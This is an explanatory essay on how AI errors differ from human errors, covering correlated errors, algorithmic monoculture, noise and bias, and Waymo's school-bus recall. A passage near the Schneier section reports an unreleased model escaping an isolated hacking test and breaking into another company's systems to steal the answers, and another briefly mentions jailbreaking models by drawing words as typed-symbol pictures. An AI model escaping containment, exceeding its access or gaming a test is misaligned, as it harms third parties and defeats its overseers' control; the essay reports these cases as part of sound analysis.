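# How AI Errors Differ from Human Errors, and What That Means for High-Stakes Work

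## Error rates and error patterns

An error rate is the share of cases that a worker, whether a person or an AI system, gets wrong. It is the usual measure of whether a machine does a job as well as the people who did it before. It leaves out the error pattern, meaning which cases the worker gets wrong, what the errors look like, and who else makes them. In high-stakes work such as medicine or law, organisations rely on checks and second opinions to catch errors before they do harm, and how well those checks work depends on the error pattern.

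Suppose two clerks each process 100 applications for a housing allowance, and each gets 10 wrong. The first clerk's mistakes are all on hard forms, such as those with a foreign pension or a disputed address. She marks the 20 forms she is unsure about, and all 10 mistakes are among them. The second clerk is as likely to get a plain renewal wrong as a foreign pension, and marks no forms. Their supervisor has time to recheck 20 forms from each clerk, and he catches every mistake on the forms he checks. With the first clerk, he checks the 20 marked forms and corrects all 10 mistakes. With the second, he has to pick 20 forms at random, so on average he corrects two mistakes and the other eight wrong decisions go out to applicants.

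Both clerks have an error rate of 10%. The catch rate, the share of errors a reviewer notices before they do harm, is 100% for the first clerk and 20% for the second. The residual error rate, the share of cases still wrong after review, is zero for the first and 8% for the second. To eliminate the second clerk's remaining errors, the supervisor would have to recheck all 100 forms, which means redoing most of the job.

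The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, acknowledges that human professionals also make mistakes. It gives four reasons why AI failures raise concerns of their own: they are new, they can happen on a large scale, it is hard to foresee when they will occur, and users tend to trust output that sounds confident. The novelty will pass, but the other three concerns depend on how predictable, detectable, and correlated the errors are. Errors are predictable if someone can tell beforehand which cases will go wrong, and detectable if they show afterwards, even to users inclined to trust the output. Scale does the most damage when errors are correlated, meaning that they occur on the same cases.

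### Predictability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an AI agent that fails on specific, foreseeable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (An agent is an AI system that acts as well as answers, for instance by issuing a refund.) They borrow a maxim from aviation and nuclear engineering that foreseeable failures are better than rarer ones that nobody can foresee. The maxim holds when error rates are equal, but it goes too far as a general rule. A clerk who makes a random mistake on one form in ten thousand is a better hire than one who gets a tenth of them wrong and marks the wrong ones, unless rechecking takes almost no effort.

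A supervisor can try to predict a worker's failures by looking at the case or by asking the worker. Looking at the case works if the worker tends to fail on cases the supervisor finds hard. Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a system fails more often on cases that people find harder. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave each test question a human difficulty score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage of average people who would fail it. Unscrambling a three-letter word scored 18, and a sixteen-letter one scored 97.

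Low concordance misleads people into trusting models with easy tasks that the models may fail. Zhou and colleagues use addition as an example. Early models failed at simple sums so regularly that nobody used them for addition. Later models could add fifty-digit numbers, and someone who has seen one do so may trust its answer to 3913 plus 92 without checking, even though it may be wrong. Failures can still be predictable when concordance is low, because they may follow a pattern that no person would guess. An assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether another model will answer a given input correctly, might learn such a pattern from a record of past successes and failures.

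Asking the worker is useful only if the worker's confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. A worker can easily have one without the other. If the second clerk wrote "90% sure" on every form, she would be perfectly calibrated, since 90 of her 100 forms are right, but the supervisor still wouldn't know which forms to recheck.

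Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Random scores would rank about half the pairs correctly. The first clerk has 90 right forms and 10 wrong ones, which make 900 pairs. Her crosses rank 800 of them correctly and tie on the other 100, where she also doubted the right form. She never gave a percentage, so there is no way to tell whether she is calibrated, but her crosses are far more useful for choosing what to recheck than the second clerk's accurate 90%.

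### Detectability

An error that nobody could have foreseen may still be easy to spot. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025) describes chatbots that told people to eat rocks or add glue to pizza. No cook would have predicted the advice about glue, but few would miss it. Other errors are predictable but hard to spot. Hospital staff may know that dose conversions for small children go wrong more often than other calculations, but a dose with a misplaced decimal point still looks like any other number.

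Zhou and colleagues sorted model answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is one in which the model declines, changes the subject or otherwise fails to answer. A model that avoids ten questions out of 100 has as many correct answers as a model that gets the same ten wrong. But the user can see at once which of the first model's answers need another look, while the second model's ten errors look plausible and have to be found among the 100 answers.

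Whether an error is caught also depends on the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. A reviewer with a strong automation bias could catch a mistake in a colleague's work but approve the same mistake from software, so a catch rate measured on human errors cannot be assumed to hold for AI errors without testing.

### Correlation

Now suppose the housing office gives the same 100 forms to two workers, each of whom gets 10 wrong, and a supervisor checks every form on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the second worker has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each form the first got wrong, so they will share about one error. The supervisor sees about 18 disagreements and settles them, and about one wrong form gets through. If the two workers make identical errors, the supervisor sees no disagreements and all ten wrong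 forms get through. The second pair looks more reliable because its members never disagree.

Error correlation is the degree to which two workers are wrong on the same cases beyond what chance predicts. The correction for chance is necessary because accurate workers agree on most things anyway: two workers who are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of cases even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with image-recognition programs by a measure that makes this correction. They count the cases on which two observers are both right or both wrong, subtract the share that independence would produce, and divide by the largest possible value of that difference:

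κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two workers each get 90 of the same 100 forms right, their expected agreement by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If they share five errors, they are both right on 85 forms and both wrong on five, so their observed agreement is 0.90 and κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

| Errors in common (of 10 each) | Forms on which the two disagree | κ |
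|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

People's errors are rarely independent either. Geirhos and colleagues found that human observers agreed well beyond chance on which pictures were hard to name. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, the 45 possible pairs among ten human observers had an average κ of 0.489. For two workers with ten errors each, that would mean five or six errors in common. The pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some pairs erred almost independently and others made nearly the same errors. These were quick visual tasks, very different from professional work, and observers were right between 59% and 84% of the time, but the results are enough to rule out a κ of zero as the natural human baseline.

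A high κ does not explain why two workers fail together. The forms may be hard for anyone, or both workers may have learned the rules from the same manual, which contains a misprint. The second case is a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate units fail together from one shared cause. It is more dangerous because the misprint may concern a form that everybody considers easy, so nobody thinks to recheck it.

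### Copies of one model and different models

Two copies of a language model differ in fewer ways than two human workers do. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text in reply to a request. What it has learned is stored as weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple calculating units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the network's output. The developer then loads the trained weights onto many machines, and each of these is a deployed copy. The copies all have the same weights, but they can differ in the requests they receive, the documents or software tools connected to them, and chance. They don't have the differences in work experience found even among clerks who trained at the same college.

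Different models have different weights, usually because they come from separate training runs. Brand names don't reliably show whether two products use different models. One company may sell a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, so products from two firms may be copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model from Google and a model from the firm Writer both failed on about 22% of the questions in a large multiple-choice test, and on those questions they picked the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

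Economists and computer scientists call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system or on very similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a monoculture in hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used one of a set of language models to rank them, around 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since a badly qualified applicant should be rejected everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way cannot avoid the error by applying to another firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of correlated failures among agents that share a base model, but notes that evidence from systems in actual use is still limited.

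### Why one model gives two answers

Copies of one model sometimes answer the same question differently, and a single copy may do so when asked twice. A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

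A model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

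The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the result. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model picks. After He rewrote the calculation so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do work that the standard version did in 26.

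Both birthplaces are correct, so the change in wording is not an error. But the same mechanism can make a model give the right figure on one run and a wrong one on another, and random sampling at higher temperatures does this more often.

### Random errors and shared errors

People who write about AI errors describe them in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The first appears in Schneier on Security, where Schneier and Sanders write that human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows, get worse with fatigue, and tend to come with an "I don't know". They write that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times and with full confidence, and that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

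The second description is that AI systems make the same mistakes as each other. On one multiple-choice test with four options, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. κ doesn't capture this, because it counts only whether two workers fail on the same case. Whether their wrong answers match matters for detection, because two different answers show the supervisor that something is wrong. The 33% baseline somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since wrong options are rarely equally plausible, and Kim and colleagues had no human test-takers to compare with the models.

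If errors were random, two models that each got ten of 100 questions wrong would share about one error, and there would be little reason for their wrong answers to match. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) offers a way to measure shared error. The researchers collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate, similar to asking how many piano tuners work in Chicago. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which is common to all its runs, and a remainder that varies from run to run. Averaging repeated answers from the same model can shrink the remainder but does not reduce the common error.

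There are three broad views of what this means for high-stakes work. The first is that AI errors are harder to guard against than human ones, because they are strange, confident and repeated across copies. The second is that consistent machine errors are easier to manage, because an organisation that finds a fault once can correct it everywhere. The third is that people and AI can correct each other because they err differently. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides medical evidence for this third view. The views differ on four questions of fact: whether AI fails on cases that people find easy, whether anyone can predict where it will fail, whether reviewers miss its errors more often than human ones, and whether AI systems repeat each other's mistakes more than human professionals do.

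## The view that AI errors are harder to guard against than human errors

People have spent centuries devising ways to catch each other's mistakes. In a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders list some of them. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one, and they count the instruments so that none is left inside the body. Publishers employ copyeditors, accountants enter every transaction twice, and appeal courts review lower courts' decisions.

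Schneier and Sanders think these safeguards work because human mistakes follow a familiar pattern. For instance, someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They think AI mistakes lack that pattern and differ from human mistakes in "their weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity.

If Schneier and Sanders are right, a common way of judging people doesn't work for AI models. An employer who watches an applicant solve a hard problem doesn't then test her on easy ones. But Schneier and Sanders warn that a model that can explain what makes a product profitable may still forget what money is, so seeing that it can explain this isn't enough.

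### The argument in steps

Combined with the worry that AI systems repeat each other's errors, the argument runs as follows:

1. What matters in high-stakes work is the harm that errors do after checking. (This is a judgement about what to count, not an empirical claim.)
2. Existing checks work well largely because human errors fall on hard cases, increase with fatigue and come with signs of doubt. (Empirical.)
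3. AI errors follow these patterns less closely than human errors do. (Empirical.)
4. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of AI errors than of human errors. (Empirical, since reviewers might have other ways to spot AI errors.)
5. AI systems repeat each other's errors more than human workers do, so a second opinion helps less and one fault reaches more people. (Empirical.)
6. Nobody yet has checks for AI errors that close the gap at a reasonable cost. (Empirical, and liable to change.)

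Proponents of this view conclude that, in high-stakes work, AI does more harm than humans at the same error rate, so it needs a lower error rate than humans before it can safely replace them.

The claim that existing checks depend on human patterns of error holds for only some of the safeguards on Schneier and Sanders's list. Rotating casino dealers would not help with a program, because a program doesn't tire. But an instrument count reveals a missing clamp regardless of why it is missing, and double-entry bookkeeping exposes mismatched entries whether a clerk or a program made them. An appeal helps only if the second judge is likely to see the case differently, and a second copy of the same model may not. The argument is strongest for work such as diagnosis or legal advice, where there is often nothing to count or balance and a reviewer has to decide where to look.

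The technology writer Om Malik made a similar case in April 2026 using the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of safety. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an error gets through only where the holes line up. Malik argues that the slices protect against human error because people know what the holes are, such as stolen passwords or exhausted engineers making decisions at 2 a.m. Aviation needed decades of documented accidents to find its holes, while AI has been writing code on an industrial scale for about two years.

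Malik's own examples also show that even familiar kinds of human error get past the safeguards against them. He traces the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which compromised nine US federal agencies, to an exposed password, and Facebook's six-hour outage in 2021 to a command that someone should have reviewed first. He also cites research in which people judged a machine's failure more harshly than an equivalent human one, so some of the alarm about AI errors may come from expecting machines to be perfect.

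### Concessions and remedies

In their Schneier on Security essay, Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some AI errors resemble human ones. They note that a small change in a question's wording can completely change a model's answer, and that opinion pollsters see the same thing in people. Models tend to guess familiar place names such as "America" when asked about more exotic places, which may resemble the human habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. Some models are also better at recalling the beginning and end of a long document than the middle, as people perhaps are, though training has already reduced this problem.

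Some of the tricks that make models break their rules also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is a joke. Other tricks work on models but would not fool a person. For example, one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols.

These concessions make the difference between human and AI errors a matter of degree. Schneier and Sanders support that difference with examples, but give no figures for either AI or people. They accept that people sometimes make random and incomprehensible mistakes, but say that this is rare and that organisations tend not to let people who do so make decisions.

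They suggest two remedies. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily. Or organisations could build new checks that would be impractical with people, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. They would confine AI decision-making to uses that suit its actual abilities until such remedies work.

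Repeated questioning, like averaging, does not remove errors common to all of a model's answers, and it can make them look more trustworthy. For example, a nurse may get the same wrong dose however she phrases the question. The error may seem random to her because nothing about the case looks difficult, yet it can recur in every copy of the model.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make everyone worse off

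Shared errors matter most when many organisations use the same system. People often compare this to farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also lead to worse decisions in normal times, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Accepting the risk of an occasional disaster therefore does not guarantee better decisions the rest of the time.

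In their model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for every firm, but the firms can't see it. A firm can have its own reviewer rank the candidates, so that its mistakes are independent of other firms'. Or it can buy a ranking from a common vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate but gives every customer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

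Suppose two hospitals each need a surgeon and have the same three applicants. One is a star, worth 10 points to the hospital that hires her, and the other two are worth nothing. Each hospital's own reviewer ranks the star first half the time and last the other half. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last the other 30%.

| Who uses the algorithm | Hospital A's average points | Hospital B's average points | Chance that one of them hires the star |
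|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.75 | 3.75 | 75% |
| Only A | 5.25 | 3.25 | 85% |
| Both | 3.50 | 3.50 | 70% |

When neither hospital uses the algorithm, the one that goes first hires the star half the time. If it misses her, the other hospital's reviewer has an independent 50% chance of picking her, so the hospital that goes second hires her a quarter of the time. Each hospital is equally likely to go first, so each averages 3.75 points.

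If A alone switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 5.25, and B's falls to 3.25 because its rival now finds the star more often. B can raise its average to 3.5 by switching too. Both hospitals then have the same list, so if the star is at the top, the first hospital hires her, and if she is at the bottom, neither does. Both are worse off than before the algorithm existed, but neither can gain by being the only one to return to its own reviewer, since its average would drop to 3.25.

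The algorithm misses the star 30% of the time, and a single reviewer misses her 50% of the time. But two independent reviewers both miss her only 25% of the time, so together they are less likely to miss her than the algorithm is, even though each reviewer alone is more likely to.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a general version of this result for two firms. It requires that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, no matter how accurate the human reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new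 road makes everyone's journey slower.

In the hospital example, the loss occurs only if the algorithm ranks the star first between about 67% and 75% of the time. Below that range, the second hospital would do better to keep its own reviewer, and above it, both gain from sharing the algorithm. A fast-improving system might not stay in the range for long. The loss also depends on a bad ranking putting the star last. If it put her second, one of two hospitals using the same list would always hire her.

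Most of the losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated for particular cases were small. With three firms and four candidates whose values lay between 0 and 1, each firm's hire had an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss was about 4%. They could construct much worse cases by allowing candidates who cost a firm more than they contribute.

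*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that the possible damage is limited when no candidate has a negative value. Firms that choose their advice selfishly still get at least half the total value that the best combination of choices would give them. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is a different researcher.) The proof considers the people the firms would hire under the best combination. Selfish firms may have already hired some of these people by the time their intended employers choose, in which case the value of those hires isn't lost. The others are still available, so their intended employers could do at least as well on average by switching to the advice they would use under the best combination. One of these two groups must account for at least half the total value.

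This guarantee holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, as long as each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors call the result reassuring. A guarantee of half would not reassure a hospital much, although half is the worst case. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically wrong about some candidates, and people who hold this view worry most about that kind of error.

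### Rejected by one, rejected by all

Employers' totals don't show what happens to individual applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "systemic failure" for cases in which every decision-maker fails the same person. It measures systemic failure by dividing the observed share of such people by the share expected if decisions were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse the same 1%. If both wrongly refuse the same 10%, the ratio is 10, although neither lender's error rate has changed.

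Human decision-makers can also reject the same people, since many share the same prejudices. But prejudice varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant rejected by one firm might be treated more fairly by the next. By contrast, 700 companies used hiring software from one vendor, HireVue, in 2021, although vendors may adapt their software for each client.

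Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data causes models to fail the same people. They trained groups of simple models on credit and census records, using identical records for every model in some groups and a separate sample for each model in others. The models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, even where error rates were almost the same. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares racial groups could miss it.

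Sharing a whole model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, programs built on one large image model had fewer failures in common than programs trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the large model's broader training kept the programs from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. The experiments didn't compare the programs with human decision-makers.

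Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, explain why such exclusion could be wrong even if no single decision is. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but in their view she doesn't wrong the applicants she rejects, because she doesn't owe it to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. Those applicants can apply elsewhere unless one algorithm applies the shoelace rule across the whole job market. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and a meaningless rule can't provide one.

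Algorithms can pick up such rules from accidents in their training data. Creel and Hellman describe a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which portable scanners stamped on their images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to have been scanned with one. Competition between vendors may not help if they all train on the same few datasets, so Creel and Hellman want to make decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness.

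Applicants as a group may not lose from monoculture. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that about as many people get jobs with a shared algorithm as without one, and that those who receive offers under monoculture have more choice about where to work. The harm then falls on the people the shared algorithm underrates, while others gain.

### Who holds the view in 2026

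Schneier still holds a version of the view, but his emphasis has changed. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe AI mistakes as "truly bizarre" but find that AI can be "remarkably human" when it works well. They advise managers to apply familiar principles of delegation to AI agents and to have human staff check the agents' code.

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi credited AI models with results at the level of PhD researchers. The calculus example from 2025 is now outdated, but the argument is about where the remaining errors occur, so it doesn't depend on that example. A model that proves new theorems and then gets a simple sum wrong would fit the argument well.

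Schneier's more recent essays with Barath Raghavan are more about unwanted actions than wrong answers. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) argue that ordinary software usually fails by stopping, while AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to do things nobody wanted. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment. The model escaped onto the internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers.

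*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes measuring how far an agent's conduct departs from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would give agents tempting shortcuts in a walled-off copy of a real system and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. To compare agents with people, testers would also need to put human workers through the same tests, because employees don't always behave as a reasonable person would.

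In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a reliability engineer argues that more capable models will be harder to predict. The engineer expects some companies to make AI agents the first responders to software failures. The agents will fix many of these, but one day they will make a complex failure worse, and the human engineers who step in will have to work out both the original fault and what the agents have done. People are complex too, the engineer writes, but colleagues know how to reason about each other, and an unpredictable employee wouldn't last long. This suggests that human workers seem predictable partly because employers have removed those who weren't. Organisations could select AI models in the same way if they had a good test of predictability.

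### What would weaken the view

The claim that AI errors lack human patterns would be weaker if AI systems failed mainly on cases that people find hard, a possibility Zhou and colleagues tested with their difficulty scores. It would also be weaker if a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones as well as a professional's does. Even if AI errors remain strange, reviewers might catch them as often as human errors, since strange mistakes can be easier to notice.

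The case against monoculture would be much weaker if doctors or lawyers who trained from the same textbooks shared errors as much as AI models do. Kim and colleagues measured high agreement between models, but showing that models share more errors than people do would also require measuring agreement among people doing similar work.

The view compares AI and human workers who make equally many errors, so a fall in AI's error rate would not refute it but could make it matter less in practice. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of human errors and no AI errors. An AI system with a twentieth of the human error rate would then leave half as many errors uncorrected as people do.

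## The view that consistent machine errors are easier to manage

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw much of the variety among human workers as a defect, whereas people who worry about monoculture value it because one worker may catch what another missed. He told McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable and give the same sentence in the same case. When they don't, a defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge is available. By this reasoning, a machine that makes the same mistake every time may be better than a human worker, because its owner can find the mistake by testing and correct it in every copy.

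### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out the first part of this argument in their book *Noise* (2021). They divide error into bias, the average error, and noise, the unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. An earlier article, also titled *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), explains the difference with a bathroom scale. The scale is biased but not noisy if it always reads four pounds too low, and noisy if it gives a different reading each time you step on it.

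To combine the two, statisticians square each error and take the average, which they call the mean squared error. Squaring makes an error of $2,000 count four times as much as one of $1,000. If noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, then:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This holds because each error is the average error (the bias) plus a deviation from that average. The deviations add up to zero, so when the errors are squared and averaged, the terms that multiply the bias by a deviation cancel.

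Suppose an insurance claim is worth $10,000. Four adjusters value it at $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000, so on average they are $1,000 too high. A program values it at $12,000 every time. In thousands of dollars, the figures are:

| Who values the claim | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four adjusters, picked at random | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The program | 4 | 0 | 4 |
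| All four adjusters, averaged | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program has twice the adjusters' bias but a lower mean squared error than an adjuster working alone. The insurer could reduce the error further by paying the average of all four adjusters' valuations. That would remove the noise, whereas averaging copies of the program would not change its bias. But four valuations cost four times as much as one, and most offices give each case to one person.

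Kahneman and colleagues measured how much professionals disagree by running noise audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 people at one firm and 50 at the other each put a dollar amount on two to four of them. The participants didn't know the study was about consistency. For every pair of people who judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their amounts by the average of the two. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Staff with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

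An audit of an insurance company, described in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, had similar results. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters valuing the same claim.

If judgments follow a bell curve, an average difference of 48% implies a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the typical valuation. A program that overvalued every case by 35% would have a lower mean squared error than professionals with no bias. Few insurers would keep such a program, because its overpayments would add up, while the staff's high and low valuations would partly cancel out. Kahneman and colleagues would reply that the staff's errors don't cancel, since high quotes lose customers and low quotes lose money. Errors in medicine cancel even less, because an overdose for one patient doesn't help another who got too little.

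Kahneman and colleagues count several hundred direct comparisons between people and algorithms over 60 years, on tasks such as predicting how long cancer patients will live. The algorithms were more accurate in about half and roughly as accurate as people in the rest. The researchers attribute this mainly to the algorithms' consistency.

Human judgment can be biased as well as noisy. In *the use of algorithms in society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein discusses an algorithm that did better than judges at deciding which defendants to release on bail. Judges as a group did badly with the highest-risk defendants. Sunstein attributes this to the weight they gave the current charge, a mistake that a second judge would often repeat. The strictest judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many people.

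Algorithms can have damaging biases too. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) warns that they can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, already reflect it. A noise audit would not reveal this, because auditors can measure noise by comparing judgments with one another, without knowing the right answer, but need a benchmark to measure bias. A program that undervalued every claim from one neighbourhood by the same amount would pass a noise audit.

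A more basic objection is that Kahneman and colleagues were writing about formulas, which always give the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, as Horace He's experiment showed. A hospital that replaces doctors with a language model therefore gets some noise as well as whatever bias the copies share.

### Testing on very many cases

A machine's noise and bias are at least much easier to measure than a person's. Participants in the two financial firms' audits needed about half a day for two to four cases. A developer can run a program on thousands of past cases overnight and repeat the test after every change. Testers can also submit the same application twice with only the applicant's name changed, whereas a human underwriter might notice the repetition. Test results for one copy of a program also apply to every copy that runs the same version in the same way, while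 testing one underwriter reveals little about her colleague.

But bias tests need cases with known answers. Kahneman and colleagues point out that loan officers may wait years to see whether a borrower repays and almost never learn what became of an applicant they refused. A lending program tested only on approved loans could be badly wrong about the applicants who were refused. Tests also miss situations nobody thought to include.

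A software update can introduce driving faults that earlier miles could not have revealed, even though the road supplies unexpected situations and many mistakes are obvious. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven more than 100 million miles with its software by July 2025, according to a statement by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quoted in Government Technology. Two months later, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses because of a fault introduced by a newer version of the software.

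### Repairing every copy at once

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains why the company's cars stopped and then set off too early. The software already had features to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and afterward it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car. The update to one part of the system had turned a harmless feature in another part into a fault, and most of the fleet had that fault by mid-September.

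The first known case was on September 22. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA's file on the fault, records that the agency opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and a company safety committee approved a fix on October 30. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it didn't have to ask owners to bring in their cars. When it filed the formal recall on December 10, every car already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions from it.

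Nobody could correct human drivers that quickly, because each ticket reaches only one vehicle's owner. School district police in Austin, Texas, had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles for passing the district's buses since the start of the school year, compared with 24 for Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Tickets may well work, since about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second one. But this doesn't show that people learn better than Waymo's fleet does, because an individual driver may seldom meet a stopped bus, while the fleet meets them all over the city. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, which the ticket counts don't provide.

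Waymo's violations continued after the fix. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't have it until November 17. Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, by which time the district's total had reached 24. The total had risen by five in about eight weeks, including the winter holidays, so violations had become less frequent.

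The violation on January 12 had a different cause. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The November fix removed one reason for passing a school bus, but it could not prevent a car from acting on an assistant's wrong answer.

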